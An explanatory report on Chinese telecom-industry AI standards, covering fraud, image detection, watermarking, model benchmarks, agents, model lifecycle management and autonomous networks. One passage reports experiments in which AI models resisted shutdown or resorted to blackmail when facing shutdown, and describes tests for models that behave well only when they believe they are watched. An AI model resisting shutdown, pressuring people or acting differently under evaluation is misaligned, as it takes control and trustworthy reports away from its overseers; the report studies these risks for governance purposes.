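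The 2024 list contains six standards on telecom fraud, YD/T 6024 to 6029. One covers how a phone should protect its owner from fraudulent calls, texts, web pages and apps. Another helps short-video platforms identify and warn users who are easy to deceive, based on their fixed characteristics and behaviour. Two others, on user reports and suspicious accounts, include ways to appeal, which matters because a false alarm can cut someone off from a service.

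None of the six scopes mentions AI. A phone that blocks a known fraudulent number will stop calls from it whether a person or a cloned voice is speaking. But nothing in the scopes deals directly with a call from a new number in a relative's cloned voice.

The standards on faked images are more specific. YD/T 4985-2024 contains technical requirements and test methods for detecting altered images. YD/T 6931-2026 sets requirements for the detection ability, management and performance of services that detect AI-generated images. A company that buys such a service can use the standard to decide whether to accept it. The scope gives no limit on how many generated images a service may miss or how many real photographs it may wrongly flag. YD/T 6898-2026 protects people whose likeness appears in a 3D digital human.

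Marking generated content at the source is an alternative to detecting it later. YD/T 4984-2024 describes how to test the robustness of digital watermarks in data such as images and video. CAICT's report notes that information about an image's origin is easily lost when someone compresses or edits the file, and that different companies' marking systems don't work together. The watermark standard helps with the first problem if companies use watermarks that pass its tests, but it doesn't help with the second.

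GB/T 45654-2025, TC260's national standard for generative AI services, sets the detailed limits on unlawful content. Apart from the AI terminal draft's clause on generated content, the association seems to have left this subject to TC260.

### Dangerous behaviour by a model

The three lists and the association's notice contain 391 standards. None of the standards' titles or scopes mentions humans losing control of an AI system, or a model helping someone make weapons. Each scope is only a few lines long, so the full text of a standard could still include a clause on either risk.

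Some standards could help security indirectly. YD/T 6918-2026 rates how well a company manages its models, from registration to retirement, and YD/T 6932-2026 rates how it monitors and updates them in use. A company with good records can find and withdraw a faulty model more quickly. But the main risk named in YD/T 6932-2026 is a decline in service quality. YD/T 6925-2026, on the technical abilities of agents, has five headings, and neither security nor human control is among them. China's requirement for an emergency shutdown is instead in TC260's planned mandatory standard for agents.

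CAICT, which drafts many of the association's standards, discusses these risks in its governance report. The report cites experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 runs. It also cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 84% of runs when it faced shutdown. The report warns that future systems may surpass human intelligence and that no one can be sure they will act in humanity's interests.

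The report describes ways to test for such behaviour. Testers can give a model false cues about whether it is in training, under evaluation or in real use, to see whether it behaves well only when the cues suggest it is being checked. They can hide a test for dangerous chemical or biological abilities inside an ordinary task. They can also monitor a model's written reasoning and its answers for conflicts between the two.

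One reason these tests haven't become standards may be that they are hard to repeat. A standard that supports certification needs a test that gives roughly the same result in different laboratories. CAICT argues that many AI risks depend on the situation and are difficult to reproduce, and that testers struggle to measure problems such as hallucination (false output presented as fact) and bias. It also considers it hard to calculate the probability that someone will use AI for chemical or biological weapons.

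This explains only some of the delay. CAICT has published measured hallucination rates above 10% for language models and above 30% for multimodal ones. A first standard could require developers to run specified tests before release and report the results, without setting a pass mark.

CAICT and more than 30 organisations have already launched a security benchmark for large models outside the association, through the industry alliance AIIA. The benchmark includes over a million test items and more than 20 attack methods. Its 2025 framework added a part on frontier risks.

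CAICT has also started work on an industry standard for managing the risks of AI systems. It will cover a company's organisation, procedures and risk controls throughout a system's life. CAICT doesn't mention testing for loss of control or help with weapons in its description of the project, though a requirement to do so would fit in this standard.

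## What do its standards for models, agents and computing cover?

China's communications industry standards on AI mostly describe what a product should be able to do and how to measure it. Buyers can use them to compare models, and engineers can use them as a checklist. A smaller group of standards covers how a company runs a model after release, and these are the most relevant to safety.

### The January 2026 batch

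The best overview is *91项通信行业标准编号、名称及主要内容等一览表*, a list of 91 industry standards from January 2026, in which 15 titles begin with "AI" (人工智能) and a category label. Two more lists from early 2026 add eight such titles, one in *142项通信行业标准编号、名称及主要内容等一览表* (2026) and seven in *54项通信行业标准编号、名称及主要内容等一览表*.

| Label | List of 91 | List of 142 | List of 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic and common (基础共性) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
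| Key basic technologies (关键基础技术) | 9 | 0 | 7 |
| Products and services (产品服务) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Security governance (安全治理) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The list of 91 has one security governance title, YD/T 6931, on detecting AI-generated images. The list of 142 also has one, YD/T 7073, which defines terms for the security of an AI system itself, the further problems that arise from it ("derived security", 衍生安全) and the security of its applications.

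Only one of the 15 standards has a security label, which shows that the drafters put most of their effort into other subjects. This fits the official goal of MIIT's 2024 guidelines on AI standards, which is "seizing the development opportunities in the AI industry" in CSET's translation. But the labels are a poor measure of the standards' security content. YD/T 7117 is labelled as a technology standard, although it consists of security requirements and tests for federated learning. YD/T 6918, on managing models, is labelled as a basic standard, but one of its purposes is to keep the use of models secure and compliant. The count also leaves out TC260's national standards, which contain the main security requirements for generative AI.

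The three lists don't include issue dates, effective dates or managing bodies, and MIIT/TC1 may have managed many of the labelled standards. SESEC reports that the ministry had issued 23 of that committee's standards by April 2026, and the lists also contain 23 labelled titles. The match may be a coincidence, because at least one other labelled standard, YD/T 6770, is in none of the lists.

The association's role is easier to see in telecom standards without a label. In July 2024, one of its groups passed for review a standard on 5G core networks for satellite access, which seems to be YD/T 7030 in the list of 142. If so, the standard took almost three years to go from proposal to published number. Some of the AI standards may also have started in the association before MIIT/TC1 existed.

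### Testing large models

YD/T 6921 sets the metrics and procedure for benchmark tests of large models, which give every model the same tasks and score the answers in the same way. Developers can use the standard to find weaknesses, corporate buyers to choose between models or decide whether to accept a delivery, and researchers to track a model's abilities over time.

Tracking could help safety if testers used it to follow a dangerous ability as it grew from one version to the next, but the scope of YD/T 6921 doesn't specify which abilities the tests cover.

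The national standard GB/T 45288.2, published as SAC's *人工智能 大模型 第2部分* (2025), covers similar topics to YD/T 6921 and has been in force since 28 February 2025. It has separate metrics for how well a model understands its input and how well it generates content, followed by test methods and datasets. The market regulator's rules don't allow industry standards to repeat what a recommended national standard already covers. YD/T 6921 presumably adds something, perhaps in its procedure, but the difference isn't clear from its scope.

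Standards for testing language software also cover products narrower than large models. Part 9 of the YD/T 4394 series, for example, covers programs that find opinions in text, which a tester can check against a short list of functions such as text input, sentiment analysis and the display of results. The choice of tasks matters much more in YD/T 6921, because a large model can translate, write code and answer medical questions, and no short list covers everything it might do.

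Several standards in the list of 91 deal with one type of model or product:

- **Code models (YD/T 6926).** The requirements cover general technical ability, ability in particular uses and how mature the application is.
- **Multimodal models (YD/T 6946).** These models handle images or sound as well as text. The headings are basic ability, functions and performance.
- **Image generators (YD/T 6930).** The standard covers the images a platform can generate, the service around it and supporting functions.
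- **On-device models (YD/T 6922).** The standard covers a model's ability, its adaptation to the device and the service it provides there.

These four scopes are about capability. A code model could write working programs with security holes and still do well, unless the full text includes a test for them. The security requirements for on-device models are in a separate draft on AI terminals, which TC11 is discussing.

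### How a requirement becomes a score or a grade

YD/T 6770-2026 is a standard for testing embodied AI. It sets out how to prepare the test environment, build a bank of tasks, run the tests and calculate the metrics. MIIT/TC1 prepared the standard, and MIIT approved it to take effect on 1 June 2026, according to People's Daily's *具身智能领域首份行业标准发布* (2026).

CAICT drafted the standard with more than 40 organisations, as CCTV News reported in *具身智能领域首个行业标准正式发布* (2026). The tests cover basic abilities, reasoning and the whole sequence from perceiving a situation to acting on it. The four test methods are static simulation, dynamic simulation, testing in a real environment and a combination of these. While writing the standard, the drafters built a bank of more than 10,000 tasks of 300 types, from factories, homes, shops and logistics. They also made software that generates simulated tasks and calculates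 the metrics automatically.

Suppose a tester wants to check whether a household robot can fetch a cup. In a static simulation the cup could stay in one place, while in a dynamic one somebody could move it as the robot approaches. A test in a real kitchen would add poor light and slippery surfaces. The tester could then calculate the robot's success rate.

To turn a score such as a success rate into a grade, a standard also has to define levels. YD/T 7112, on the quality of image datasets, includes grades as well as metrics and methods. An assessor might check a sample of images, count how many have the wrong label, combine this with other metrics and assign the dataset a grade. A buyer could then ask for a minimum grade without understanding each metric.

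CAICT's experts told People's Daily that a common benchmark would help buyers choose products and keep bad ones from driving out good ones. It would also help developers drop unpromising designs early. But those benefits depend on how success is defined in the tasks. A robot that knocks somebody over on its way to the cup should fail, and neither news report mentions a metric for such harm. Developers may also train their robots on the known tasks, which would raise scores without making them better at anything else.

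Benchmarks also become outdated as models improve. CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告* (2026), a report on the AI industry, describes continual upgrades to benchmark systems as the technology changes. A separate task bank helps because testers can presumably add harder tasks without rewriting the standard.

### Agents and the platforms behind them

YD/T 6925 describes the technical abilities of an AI agent under five headings: basic ability, planning, memory, tool use and execution. For example, a telecom company might ask an agent to repair a faulty mobile base station. The agent would need basic ability to understand the request, planning to work out the steps, memory to keep track of which repairs staff have already tried, tool use to query the fault database, and execution to carry out the repair by restarting the equipment.

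Each of these abilities makes the agent more useful, but most also make its mistakes more serious. An agent that can only plan might suggest restarting the wrong base station, which an engineer could reject. An agent that is also good at using tools and carrying out plans could cut off thousands of customers before an engineer looked at its plan. Since YD/T 6925 has no heading for human control, a company that uses it to choose an agent would need another standard to decide what the agent may do alone.

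Two standards cover platforms for "model as a service", in which customers use a model over the network instead of running it themselves. YD/T 6923 covers platforms that provide the models, under four headings: deployment, testing, management and operation of the service. YD/T 6924 covers platforms for building applications, including basic components, tools for making agents, the management and integration of applications, and the running of the platform.

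Platforms matter for safety because many applications can depend on one model. An operator that finds a serious fault can replace the model for all its customers at once, and a test before deployment protects more people than a test by a single customer. The testing heading in YD/T 6923 could include tests for harmful behaviour, but the scope mentions only general testing of the model service.

### Running and withdrawing a model

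YD/T 6918 and YD/T 6932 are maturity standards for MLOps, the routine work of developing, releasing and maintaining AI models. They rate how well an organisation does this work.

YD/T 6918 covers a model's registration, storage, sharing, service management, evaluation and withdrawal (退出). Registration gives the company a record of each model it has. YD/T 6932 covers the model in use, under headings that include monitoring and maintenance, risk control, and configuration and change management.

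Together these practices could help a company deal with a dangerous fault. Suppose a customer service model starts giving callers other people's account details after an update. Staff could detect the problem through monitoring, use the change records to find which update caused it, and check the register for other places the company uses the same version. They could then withdraw that version and return to an earlier one.

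The scopes don't specify how serious a fault must be before the company withdraws a model, how quickly it must act or whether it must tell users and regulators. YD/T 6932 mainly covers monitoring for a decline in service quality, which can miss a model that works well but does something harmful, such as helping a user write malware. The company would have to add its own checks for harmful output.

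The withdrawal process works best for models that a company runs on its own servers. Once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, it can stop distributing the model but can't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

A related standard for telecom operators, YD/T 7012 in the list of 142, describes a system for managing the models that help run their mobile networks. It covers the system's functions, the services it must provide and the format of information about the models.

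A group in the association is also working on how organisations control and audit their IT systems. It belongs to the association's internet and applications committee, TC1, a different body from MIIT/TC1. According to CCSA (2025), more than 30 representatives of companies and other organisations attended the group's meeting in Beijing on 16 October 2025. Topics included the operation of AI computing systems and large models for auditing. The group passed two drafts for review and nine drafts for comments, and approved five proposals for new standards. Audits could help show whether a company follows its procedures for monitoring and withdrawal.

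### Data for training

Xiao, Li, Huang and a colleague argue in *Construction methods and practice of high-quality datasets for telecommunications large model training* (2026) that data quality has become the "core bottleneck" for large models built for one industry. The four, who work at China Mobile's Guangdong branch and CAICT, write that telecom operators have an advantage because operators hold enormous amounts of data from different parts of their business. CAICT's industry report describes a similar change in AI generally, from collecting as much data as possible to putting quality first.

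YD/T 6486, in *120项通信行业标准编号、名称及主要内容等一览表*, gives a general method for assessing AI datasets and covers how an organisation manages quality through its processes, assessments and internal rules. YD/T 7112 and YD/T 7113, in the list of 54, apply dataset assessment to images and speech, with grades for each. YD/T 7114 covers platforms that prepare data for large models, from taking it in to supplying it for training, and has a heading for security.

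The list of 54 includes six labelled standards on data and federated learning. TC601, the association's big data committee, works in this field and may have drafted some of them, but they could also have come from MIIT/TC1.

Good data can make a model safer. An emergency call system, for example, may misunderstand people with a regional accent if the speech data it was trained on includes few of them. But an accurate, well-labelled dataset can still contain private conversations or instructions for making a weapon, and quality grades help with such content only if their metrics cover it. TC260's standard for generative AI does set limits on illegal content in training data.

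### Computing centres

CCSA reported in its newsletter that China had 788 EFLOPS of computing capacity for AI in 2025. One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second. Standards for this computing infrastructure cover everything from the building to the basic software.

YD/T 6890 sets requirements for the structure, cabling, power, water, heating and cooling of centres designed for AI. YD/T 6961 gives the tests for accepting a finished centre, which cover liquid cooling, power supply, fire protection, security monitoring, servers and network switches.

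YD/T 6947 covers clusters, the groups of linked machines that train large models or run them for users. It sets requirements for the main components and for the whole system. Both are necessary because thousands of fast chips can still train a model slowly if the network between them is congested. YD/T 6960 sets requirements for that network, including its reliability and security, and YD/T 6959 provides the matching tests. YD/T 6948 covers operators, the basic calculations, such as matrix multiplication, that make up a language model. It is meant to help developers connect AI software with different chips.

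YD/T 2441-2025, which replaces a 2013 standard, grades entire computing centres. It covers ordinary data centres, AI computing centres and supercomputing centres, and grades them on six aspects: energy saving, availability, security, service, computing power and efficiency, and carbon emissions.

The association clearly produced one standard in this field, YD/T 6116.1, which it completed in 2024. The standard provides a framework for linking computing centres so that customers can find and use capacity from different providers. It defines each party's responsibilities and sets basic security requirements. The association says that it and CAICT's cloud computing and big data institute had begun testing against the standard by November 2025. This extends the association's conformity verification beyond databases.

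Most of the safety content in these standards concerns risks to the equipment, such as fires, power cuts and unauthorised access, and has little to do with what customers train on the machines. A platform that meets YD/T 6920 allocates chips to large-model jobs, so its records could show who is training an unusually powerful model. The standard's scope covers managing resources, scheduling jobs and running the platform, but doesn't mention checking a customer's purpose or reporting very large training runs to a regulator.

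### AI in telecom networks

AI also helps run the networks. YD/T 6910 describes what a data network should be able to do at each level of autonomy. The telecom industry usually numbers the levels from 0, where staff do everything by hand, to 5, where the network runs itself. The standard covers operation and maintenance, with separate requirements for managing the network, controlling routes and forwarding data.

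Other standards apply levels to particular networks. YD/T 7008 covers mobile networks, including the use of AI to save energy in 5G radio equipment. For example, the network could switch off some equipment at night, when few people are using the network. An engineer might approve each change at a low level, while the system would decide at a higher level. Similar standards cover optical, access and internet protocol (IP) networks, and YD/T 7018 provides a way to calculate the level of an IP network.

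These levels measure how much a network can do without people, and a higher level is not always safer. An automated system can repair a fault in seconds, but it can also spread a wrong setting through the network before an engineer notices, which could interrupt emergency calls. YD/T 7013 may help here because it covers how autonomous networks handle abnormal events. The level standards' scopes don't mention any point at which a person must approve a decision.

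Another standard, YD/T 7014, covers "intent management". An operator gives the network a goal, and the system works out how to reach it. This saves work, but the operator has to state the goal carefully. For example, a network with the goal of using less energy might reduce coverage in a village unless the operator sets a minimum.

Some network standards affect physical safety more directly. YD/T 6965 sets 5G performance requirements for highly automated driving. YD/T 7075 covers robots that doctors control remotely during blood vessel procedures, and includes requirements for system safety.

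The association is also preparing for networks that connect AI agents, through a subgroup of TC5's working group on core networks and AI applications. At its second meeting, on 8 July 2025, the subgroup held a seminar on robots and communication networks for more than 60 experts from over 20 organisations, according to CCSA. Speakers described robots that need very short delays to respond to people in real time, and groups of robots that have to coordinate their work. China Mobile's research institute showed a prototype network for agents, and Huawei presented trends in the protocols that agents use to communicate.

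The experts then discussed which uses would come first, what network quality different robots need and which protocols to choose. The subgroup plans to study uses, requirements and key technologies, and to build demonstrations with companies. A protocol for agents will need ways to prove an agent's identity and to trace an instruction back to the person who authorised it. The association's account of the seminar does not list either among the topics discussed.
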